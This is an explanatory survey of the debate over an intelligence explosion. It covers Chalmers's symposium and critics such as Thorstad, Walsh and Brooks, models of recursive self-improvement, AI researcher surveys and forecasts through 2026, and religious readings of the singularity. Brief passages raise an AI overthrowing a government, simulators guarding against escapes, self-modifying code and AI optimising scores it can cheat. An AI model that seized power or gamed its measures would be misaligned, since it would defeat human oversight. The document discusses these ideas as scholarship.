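In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) recalls a party after a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where he and Chalmers agreed that Chalmers's talk on the singularity would suit a special issue of the journal. The contributions filled two issues, with 26 articles by philosophers, AI researchers, scientists in several other fields and two writers. In his response, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted about four articles that considered a singularity likely, eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that were thoroughly sceptical.

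#### Supporters and sympathizers

The supporters were Kurzweil, the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the physicist Frank Tipler. Schmidhuber thought philosophers should discuss the subject less abstractly, because his "Gödel machines", programs that rewrite themselves once they can prove the change is an improvement, were already well along in development. Chalmers answered that practice lagged far behind the theory. Tipler argued that the laws of physics require artificial intelligence to manage the collapse of the universe. Chalmers doubted the physics and pointed out that human-level intelligence might be enough for the task.

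Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the evolutionary argument. Intelligent beings always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it fails on almost every other one, so this fact alone does not show that producing intelligence is easy. They looked for evidence free of this bias, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses. Chalmers found their analysis persuasive enough to rely mainly on brain emulation instead.

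Murray Shanahan suggested in *Satori before singularity* (2012) that an AI might lack the division between subject and object that is built into human thinking. Chalmers noticed that Shanahan's superintelligent beings shared Shanahan's own philosophical views, and joked that such beings would surely be dualists like himself. Steinhart's *The Singularity* (2012) pointed to the topic's links with metaphysics and the philosophy of religion.

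#### The mild sceptics

Jesse Prinz relied on Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that if superintelligent beings run many simulated worlds, most minds like ours are in one. Prinz concluded that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already and people are living in a simulation it produced. He added that the simulators would probably destroy these people before they became a threat. Chalmers replied that simulators would probably run millions of worlds at once without watching them, as scientists leave computers running overnight, and could guard against escapes without destroying anyone.

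Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter, because human intelligence was already growing through culture and rising IQ scores. Chalmers calculated that at three points a decade, IQ would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but is nowhere near the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a person.

Daniel Dennett, who had argued with Chalmers about consciousness for years, said little about the intelligence explosion. In *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), he treated Chalmers's paper as a detective story in which the puzzle was why its author believed both that machines could be conscious and that consciousness is a further fact that physical knowledge leaves open. Dennett thought the neuron-replacement argument should have led Chalmers to give up the second belief. Chalmers answered that the argument puts brains and computers on a par but doesn't explain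 consciousness in either.

Dennett's one objection to the main argument was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still track something people care about. Dennett also thought dependence on the internet was a much more serious threat than the singularity. Goebel (2025), in *Dualism (5)*, quotes him calling thought about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime". Chalmers answered that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, leaving thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

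Dennett and Chalmers both kept their positions. Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, compared the idea to an urban legend. Brockman (2019), in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, reports that the two discussed that question in March 2019 in Brooklyn, before an audience of more than 1,200. Popular accounts misread Chalmers even though his premises were precise. Goebel writes that Chalmers promoted the idea of the internet becoming conscious, which is one of Vinge's scenarios and not part of Chalmers's argument.

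#### The thorough sceptics

Several of these contributors doubted that machines could reach human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed that neurons adapt, and Francis Heylighen that thinking depends on a body and its surroundings. Chalmers replied that engineers could simulate the adaptation and give the machine a body, and that he had allowed centuries for this work. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers answered that if people are ordinary computers, mice and Einstein belong to the same class, which may also include intelligence far greater than Einstein's.

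The AI researcher Drew McDermott made the most important objection, that intelligence could keep increasing forever by ever smaller gains and never pass a certain limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions excluded this, because each machine had to exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. His argument is then valid, but the forecast could still fail because such machines may stop appearing. Chalmers accepted that the proportionality thesis was the real issue and was mildly disappointed that no contributor had focused on it. Awret reports that Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, did suggest that the ability to design machines might show diminishing returns, but Chalmers's response covers only Aleksander's other arguments.

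A teacher at a discussion in Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of the argument. A superteacher could train people to be even better teachers, who could do the same for others, so a "teaching explosion" should follow. Nobody expects one, probably because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. The parody shows that Good's argument also needs a reason to think that machine design has no similar limit nearby.

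Imprint Academic reprinted Chalmers's paper in a 2016 book edited by Awret. *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 volume with Modis's chapter on S-curves, also printed replies to some of its chapters. Its editors required a singularity hypothesis to include a quantity, a claim that its growth accelerates, and a claim that this growth leads to a break in history. In the volume, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute made the case for an intelligence explosion, and Hanson replied. Muehlhauser and Salamon also answered McDermott's appeal to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. They agreed that it was probably true but denied that it counted against an explosion, because people design far better than mice do without solving the hardest problems efficiently.

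### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, examined the growth assumptions that the symposium had largely neglected. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he granted for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denied that anyone had given good reasons to expect them to become orders of magnitude more intelligent soon afterwards. He considered that prediction an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and cited the 1960 population equation as a warning against extrapolating from a curve.

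How extraordinary the claim is depends on how fast intelligence is supposed to grow. Thorstad points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion. But Chalmers required only that AI++ arrive within decades of AI+, so this growth would be fast enough for him. Thorstad's objections are more damaging to Bostrom, who thought the change would probably take between minutes and a few years.

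#### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent much more on that research.

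Chalmers's remarks on diminishing returns came a decade too early to be an answer to Thorstad. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson addressed the problem directly in a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought. They accepted that ideas get harder to find, but pointed out that AI researchers would also become more numerous and more capable. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, and its effort grows in step with its software, each doubling of efficiency takes

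2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 2, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last and progress explodes. With r = 1, the doublings are equally long. With r = ½, each takes twice as long as the last. Eth and Davidson thought the available estimates for AI software made r greater than 1 somewhat more likely than not, at least at first.

In Thorstad's semiconductor figures, research effort doubled about four times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion if the researchers improve along with their product. In practice, chips cannot improve themselves this quickly because every new generation needs new factories.

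#### Bottlenecks

A single slow step can limit how much a whole process speeds up. In Thorstad's example, engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's work as much as they like but cannot speed up the rest, so the program never runs more than ten times faster. In AI research, the slow step may be experiments, since even a brilliant researcher has to wait for computers to train a test model.

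Suppose the number of chips is fixed, so research effort grows only with the square root of software efficiency. The exponent in the formula then becomes 1/r − ½. This moderate shortage of computing power is enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 26 per cent longer than the last, whereas without the bottleneck it would take about 11 per cent less time.

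In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers could readily replace computing power. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI systems, extra researchers were of little use without more computing power. Data on only four companies were not enough to determine which model was right.

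#### Physical limits

Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them onto a chip makes it harder to cool. Thorstad concludes that any way of improving AI will eventually meet such limits. This is surely true, but how far away the limits are matters more. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Physics evidently allows much more intelligence per watt than present computers achieve. Chalmers made a similar but more general point when he wrote that evolution was unlikely to have stopped near the highest possible intelligence.

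#### More computing power, modest gains

The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent as a result. He cites research that found exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding.

For chess and Go, this depends on the scale. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and each 400-point gain multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had already warned that rescaling the measure can make the proportionality thesis true or false.

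Thorstad invited defenders to propose a better measure and mentioned one himself, a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent of them in 2024. That December, the company's o3 solved 76 per cent, and with 172 times as much computing power it solved 88 per cent. By late 2026, the best models had nearly solved a harder successor to the test. The jump from 5 to 76 per cent shows that a new training method can bring sudden progress, but the further 12 points required far more computing power, as Thorstad would expect. Because scores stop at 100 per cent, the test cannot show whether intelligence is growing exponentially.

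#### Weak positive arguments

Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes the evidence defenders had offered. Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about later growth. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without inventing anything similar. Bostrom assumed that AI had doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, but the effort put into improving chips had risen eighteenfold.

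These criticisms show that the hypothesis lacked support, but Thorstad's stronger claim that its falsity "should be uncontroversial" does not follow from them. He also argued that doubts about the hypothesis weaken the case that AI could wipe out humanity, because slower progress gives people more time to react. He acknowledged that some newer arguments for that danger do not need an intelligence explosion, although he thought they had more left to prove.

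### Which premises have evidence now

Chalmers's premise that people can build human-level AI looks much more plausible than it did in 2010. His two main arguments for it, that people could emulate a brain or repeat evolution, turned out not to matter much because developers did neither. They used machine learning, which he had listed as another possible route, and progressed faster than he expected. Few of the people who raised philosophical objections in 2012 predicted that the remaining gaps in AI's abilities would be in seeing and handling objects.

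The step to AI+ also has support. Machine learning has proved to be the kind of method Chalmers had in mind, since developers have repeatedly improved their models with more data, more computing power and better training. In parts of mathematics, the models have already done what the best human specialists could not. But they meet his definition of AI+ only in some fields, so the version of his argument that does not rely on a single measure of intelligence fits them better than the original.

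There is less evidence for the step to AI++, although AI systems have begun to contribute to their own development. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had made an important part of the training software for its Gemini models 23 per cent faster. This shortened Gemini's overall training time by only 1 per cent, a small example of Thorstad's bottleneck.

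The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, adapts Schmidhuber's idea for practical use. It uses tests instead of proofs, and keeps the changes to its own code that appear to work. It raised its score on a set of real programming problems from 20 to 50 per cent. But it rewrote only the tools around a language model, not the model itself, so the experiment could not show whether a more intelligent model would design a still better one.

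A test of the proportionality thesis would have to separate AI's contribution to progress from the effects of other growing inputs. While AI took over more of the research, companies were also hiring people, buying chips and building data centres, and any of these could explain faster progress. It would be strong evidence for the thesis if progress kept accelerating while the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed, but no company has had a commercial reason to run that experiment.

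## How AI researchers judged the idea, 2008 to 2026

Magazines, professional bodies and pollsters asked engineers and AI researchers whether they expected an intelligence explosion. In 2008 and 2009 most answers were sceptical. In later surveys, researchers were about evenly divided over the argument for one, and between 2016 and 2023 their forecast date for human-level AI moved more than a decade earlier. Pollsters mostly avoided the word "singularity" because people often used it for different events.

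### What the engineers' magazine collected in 2008

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special issue on the singularity. Its editor, Glenn Zorpette, wrote in *Waiting for the Rapture* that most of the invited writers had neither embraced nor rejected the idea in public. The magazine also printed short opinions from ten prominent people, which Andy Ross reproduced in *IEEE Special Report: The Singularity*. According to a blog post, *The Singularity: An IEEE Spectrum Special Report* (2008), only three of the ten expected a singularity within 70 years. The ten included company founders, an investor and a psychologist but few AI researchers, so they were a poor sample of the field.

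#### The date

Douglas Hofstadter, who studied computer models of thought, said a singularity might happen someday but probably not in the next couple of centuries. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, expected AGI to emerge gradually and not before 2030, which would make the singularity "a period, not an event". He said AGI would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought this might take 10 years or 100.

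Language models passed the second target in about fifteen years, but manual dexterity has proved harder to achieve in robots. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

#### The mechanism

Jeff Hawkins, whose company modelled the human neocortex, expected machines to become more intelligent than people, perhaps quickly. But he said runaway growth in intelligence would never happen, because exponential growth uses up exponentially growing resources and because intelligence comes largely from experience and training. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related point, writing that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust". He also listed domed cities and jet packs as futures that had never arrived, though such examples do not help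 predict which imagined futures will.

Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, admitted that he did not know why he was sceptical of the singularity. He suggested that evolution had given humans much more than intellect, including fingers that can manipulate things, and he could not see machines closing that gap.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized the habit of assuming that past trends will continue. He doubted that progress was accelerating at all, since his grandmother, born in the 1880s, had seen the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, while he had seen mainly computers. One reader replied with a long list of inventions since about 1957, but argued that past acceleration was only supporting evidence and that the real question was whether people could build a self-improving AI.

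Nordmann's main example was brain-computer interfaces, which had sped up from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that they would be as fast as speech by 2020, which he considered far-fetched because sending each bit took so much concentration. At the rate of improvement he quoted, they would have reached conversational speed around 2013. The implants of 2023 reached about half that speed. The forecast was too optimistic but much less absurd than he thought, because researchers avoided the problem of concentration by decoding attempted speech directly.

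#### The tone

Zorpette objected to the singularity partly because its believers had set dates that conveniently allowed them to escape death. His answer to why a journalist should question Kurzweil's promise of indefinite life was a bare assertion: "Because we all know it's wrong." The suspicion about dates can be checked against forecasts. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no clear tendency for forecasters to place it just within their own lifetimes. However, more than a third of the predictions put it about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

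A milder complaint was that the singularity should not distract from present problems. The entrepreneur Eric Hahn, one of the three who expected a singularity fairly soon, thought it mattered less than improving the health and education of living people. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that superintelligent AI was possible within a century, but this was no reason to neglect war, poverty or disease.

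### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the main professional society for AI researchers. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's stated reasons for the study included Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009) also mentioned growing public concern, and pointed to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and the film based on it.

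The 25 panelists included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Barbara Grosz. They worked in three groups, on the pace and control of AI, on shorter-term problems, and on ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and phone, most of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The panel chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman stressed that the biologists had faced a sudden breakthrough and a moratorium on research, whereas AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

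The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. But the panelists agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable for reducing unexpected outcomes. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms. The group on pace and control suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable.

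Horvitz and Selman did not give that explanation in their interim report. They recorded a shared opinion but no argument that a critic could test, and they oddly assured the public that an event was unlikely while asking for a clearer definition of it. The opinion was still some evidence, because the people who held it knew how badly AI systems of the time worked, but it was better evidence about the next few years than about the next few decades.

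The panel's recommendations have lasted better. It also called for AI systems that can explain their reasoning, and for research on malware that might use AI to study its victims, though the panelists knew of no such attacks then. In November 2026, the journalists Lee and Thompson (2026) included a possible AI-driven security crisis in *The five most important debates in AI right now*.

### Walsh: superhuman machines without a runaway

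In February 2016, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, supplied the arguments that the panel had left out. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), he predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, and said many of his colleagues agreed. He denied only that the machines' intelligence would then grow exponentially and exceed people's by orders of magnitude, and gave six reasons.

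| Argument | Walsh's claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-thinking dog | Speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent | True, but faster chips let models learn from far more data |
| Anthropocentric | Human intelligence is not a special tipping point | Models passed people at different times in different fields, with no sudden change |
| Meta-intelligence | Skill at a task is not skill at improving one's own learning | Weaker, since AI now helps to improve AI |
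| Diminishing returns | Each improvement may be smaller than the last | Unsettled |
| Limits of intelligence | Limits may lie not far above human ability | None found yet |
| Computational complexity | Exponential growth cannot overcome the hardest problems | True, but many useful problems are easier |

The example of a dog that thinks faster but still cannot play chess comes from Vinge. Walsh added that human intelligence depends on years of experience, which faster hardware might not replace. Faster hardware did provide a kind of experience, by letting models train on more text than a person could ever read. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on roughly 11 trillion words, about 5,000 times as many. People still learn far more from each word, and the models compensate by training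 on more text.

Walsh considered the argument about meta-intelligence one of the strongest. He observed that neural networks had become very good at recognizing speech without getting any better at designing neural networks, and that people had worked hard for every improvement. He was replying to Chalmers, who had written that "we" would soon be able to improve the learning algorithm behind a human-level AI. But Chalmers meant that people would make this first improvement, so the machine's inability to make it doesn't count against his argument. People did make such an improvement quite soon, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017.

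Machines have since begun to do some of the work. AlphaEvolve, for example, sped up the training of Google's models. Walsh's evidence therefore no longer holds, but his distinction still does, because a system can be excellent at writing training code and still be poor at choosing which research ideas to pursue.

Roman Yampolskiy answered all six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He had made similar ones a year before Walsh, but had also weighed the evidence on the other side and leaned towards expecting a singularity. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answered Walsh's dog argument by suggesting that an AI may also develop better mental representations, so it could surpass people in the quality of its thought as well as its speed. Walsh's case against a special threshold at the human level is harder to answer, but it proves little about a runaway, because he accepted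 that some other level might be a tipping point. That level is probably defined by skill at AI research, which a machine could reach before it can do everyday tasks such as folding laundry.

### Brooks and the seven mistakes

Brooks had become much more impatient by September 2017. In an essay on his website, which *MIT Technology Review* printed in October as "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions", Brooks (2017) described seven habits of thought that lead to bad forecasts:

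1. overestimating a technology in the short run and underestimating it in the long run;
2. treating future technology as magic;
3. assuming that a machine that performs one task well has a person's wider competence;
4. using words such as "learning" for very different abilities;
5. expecting exponential growth to continue;
6. imagining one dramatic invention in an otherwise unchanged world, as films do;
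7. forgetting how slowly people deploy new technology.

To explain the second mistake, Brooks imagined showing Isaac Newton a smartphone. Newton could not explain it, so he would not know its limits. He might expect it to run forever without charging, or to turn lead into gold. Brooks said people make this mistake about superintelligence when they tell a critic that he does not understand how powerful it will be. Nobody can refute a claim about a machine with no stated limits. This is a fair complaint about the strong form of Vinge's prediction horizon, but it does not apply to arguments that specify what a machine could do and how fast.

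His example of the fifth mistake was the iPod. Its largest memory grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, close to a doubling every year. Ten more doublings would have produced a 160,000-gigabyte device by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256, because customers did not need more. The example shows that exponential growth can stop for lack of demand long before it reaches a physical limit. Demand for computing power in AI has not yet run out.

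Brooks also made the testable claim that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student after one month of a first programming course. He concluded that AI was a long way from improving AI. His claim about programs may have been true in 2017, but within about six years language models could explain and correct such a page, and by 2026 they were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Understanding code was a sensible sign to watch for, but it appeared much sooner than Brooks seemed to expect.

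Brooks has done better on deployment. Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* quotes him as saying that nearly all innovations in robotics and AI take "far, far, longer" to spread than people expect. He has also tested himself on this by publishing dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel in 2018 and grading them every January. Few forecasters on either side have kept such a public record. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes a section on what surprised him and what he missed.

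### What the surveys asked and found

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom made one of the first serious attempts to measure opinion across the field. They surveyed 549 people, of whom 170 replied, in four groups: participants at conferences on the theory of AI, participants at conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited AI authors, of whom 29 replied. Assuming that science continued without serious disruption, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2040 machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

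Müller and Bostrom then asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance within two years of human-level machines and 75 per cent within thirty. The most-cited authors were more doubtful, giving 5 and 50 per cent. Many of the other respondents had chosen to attend a conference about AGI.

Katja Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by writing to everyone who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016 they received 352 replies, a response rate of 21 per cent. They repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents and in 2023 with 2,778. Their milestone was much harder to reach because it required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

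| Survey | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Most professions, at the level of a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same | 2047 |

The forecast date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people hardly changed in six years. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, and in 2023 those respondents' forecast was 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap shows that the wording of a question can affect forecasts more than respondents' knowledge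 does.

#### The question about an explosion

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, their improvements would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In 2016, 12 per cent of respondents rated the argument quite likely to be correct, 17 per cent likely, 21 per cent about even, 24 per cent unlikely and 26 per cent quite unlikely.

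In such surveys, half of AI researchers, or a small majority in 2022 and 2023, gave the intelligence explosion argument at least an even chance of being right. In 2016, however, 50 per cent thought it unlikely and only 29 per cent thought it likely. The median estimate in that survey was a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching the human level. Most researchers thus took the explosion seriously but did not expect it, a clear change from the AAAI panel's scepticism.

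Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that in an AAAI survey published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The researchers were judging only this route to general intelligence, and developers have since combined larger models with new training methods.

#### The newest forecasts

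The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, together with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Patel wrote in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 could already solve such problems.

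In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when most of its panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this agreement would come before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date was 2050, and the corresponding date for superforecasters was 2047.

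Because of this condition, the experts' figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and an even chance by the late 2050s. The experts were more confident about the near future, but may have underestimated progress there as well. They expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

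Over nine months, the experts' average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale of technological importance where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9.

### Researchers who changed their minds

Hofstadter's change of mind was the most striking because he had been specific about what machines could not do. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds and machines, he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. In 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that the language model GPT-3 was clueless, citing its answer of "October 2016" when he and a colleague asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time.

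A year later he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared machines would soon eclipse humanity. He gave two main reasons. Computers kept reaching goals he had thought very distant, in chess, Go, translation and then general conversation. And language models did this with networks that pass signals in only one direction, whereas he had believed deep thought required loops. He still disliked what the models wrote, and in the same month attacked GPT-4's imitation of his prose as hollow. His reasons are good evidence against the view that human-level AI had to wait for an understanding of the mind, though his fear is not a testable forecast.

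Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, also changed their estimates in 2023. Hinton had thought general-purpose AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but now said 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He had come to believe that digital minds have an advantage over brains, because identical copies of a model can each learn something different and share it almost instantly. After seeing what ChatGPT and its successor could do, Bengio reduced his estimate for superhuman AI from decades or centuries to a range similar to Hinton's.

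Erdil has moved in the same direction but is still among the more cautious. In 2025 he discussed with Patel his view that AGI was another three decades away. By the debate of 27 November 2026, his median date for full automation was 2040. Patel summarized Erdil's estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 as about 20 per cent. Erdil himself said 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50 per cent. Earlier that month, Paul Christiano saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*).

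Mark Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that debates of this kind are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history of technology rather than factual ones about AI. That fits many disputes over what "transformative" means, but it fits the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo less well. They disagree mainly about how far AI researchers could improve AI with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, and Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect an improvement of many orders of magnitude. Eth and Davidson raised the same question about r against Thorstad, and experiments could at least narrow it.

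### Terms that people can test

Polls that used the word "singularity" produced answers that were hard to combine. Emerj, a research firm, had to sort its respondents' replies into six categories, among them a merger with machines, brain emulation, slow "intelligence creep" and an intelligence explosion. An average date across such different events would be meaningless. When *IEEE Spectrum* returned to the subject in 2017, it asked about human-level AI instead. The answers ranged from 2029 to "maybe many hundred years" (Crowder 2017), but they concerned roughly the same event.

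In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separated three claims that people in AI safety often make together: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. The singularity of popular futurism usually combined all three, so evidence for the first could seem to support the third. Researchers now have a separate term for each stage.

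"Recursive self-improvement" applies to the first claim, and researchers can look for it inside AI companies by asking what share of the research AI does and how much it speeds up progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one milestone, the "Automated Coder", as reached when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect if AI systems reached certain results in AI research. The sample was too small for firm conclusions, but the questions tied each forecast to something observable.

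Definitions of recursive self-improvement still vary. Lee and Thompson define it as a threshold beyond which AI improves itself without human intervention, whereas others use the term for any loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Such loops began years ago, but AI has not crossed Lee and Thompson's threshold, so the claim in a headline that recursive self-improvement "has started" may be true or false depending on the definition.

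Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, argues that AI research is well suited to automation because it offers many clear ways to score progress. He suggests measuring how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Cindy Wu objected that choosing a score that machines cannot cheat is most of the work of making AGI. If she is right, AI could improve quickly on every existing measure and still need people to notice that it was optimizing for the wrong one.

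"AGI" applies mainly to the second claim, because it describes what a system can do. Testers can compare an AI with professionals task by task, as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires. But estimated dates for AGI range from the past, under loose definitions, to the 2050s, under strict ones, so a date is useful only with its definition. The term also describes only human-level ability, so researchers need "superintelligence" for anything far beyond it.

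The term "transformative AI" covers the third claim. Holden Karnofsky, the institute's early critic, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Economists can look for such a transition in growth rates. The definition doesn't specify how the AI works or whether it resembles a mind, so it could include many specialized systems that together change the economy. But the evidence arrives late. In 1780 nobody could have confirmed an industrial revolution from the national accounts, and a government that waits for such proof of transformative AI may have little time left to prepare.

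## The singularity read as religion and as ideology

While researchers were replacing "singularity" with terms they could test, other scholars asked why people believed in it. Some compared the idea to a religion because it promises a transformed world and an escape from death. Others called it an ideology that serves the people who build AI. Both readings include checkable claims about history and influence, which require different evidence than the claim that no singularity will happen.

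### Apocalyptic AI

The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci developed the religious comparison in most detail. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he argued that popular books on robotics had merged science with the apocalyptic thought of early Judaism and Christianity. An apocalypse, in the original sense, is a text in which God reveals hidden things, often including how the present world will end. Geraci's examples include the Book of Revelation and the Jewish text 4 Ezra. His modern evidence comes mainly from two books by Moravec, *Mind Children* and *Robot*, and two by Kurzweil.

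| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Evil makes good people suffer | A slow, failing body holds back the mind |
| A coming transformation | God soon defeats evil and founds a new kingdom | Evolution soon produces superhuman machines and a world of computation |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People upload their minds into robots, then into virtual bodies |
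| Escape from death | The dead rise to eternal life | Copies make minds immortal, and simulations bring back the dead |

Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019) adds that the order of events is similar. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the old world with a new one. Moravec expected robots to give people an easy life on Earth before minds left biology behind and spread through the universe as a "Mind Fire".

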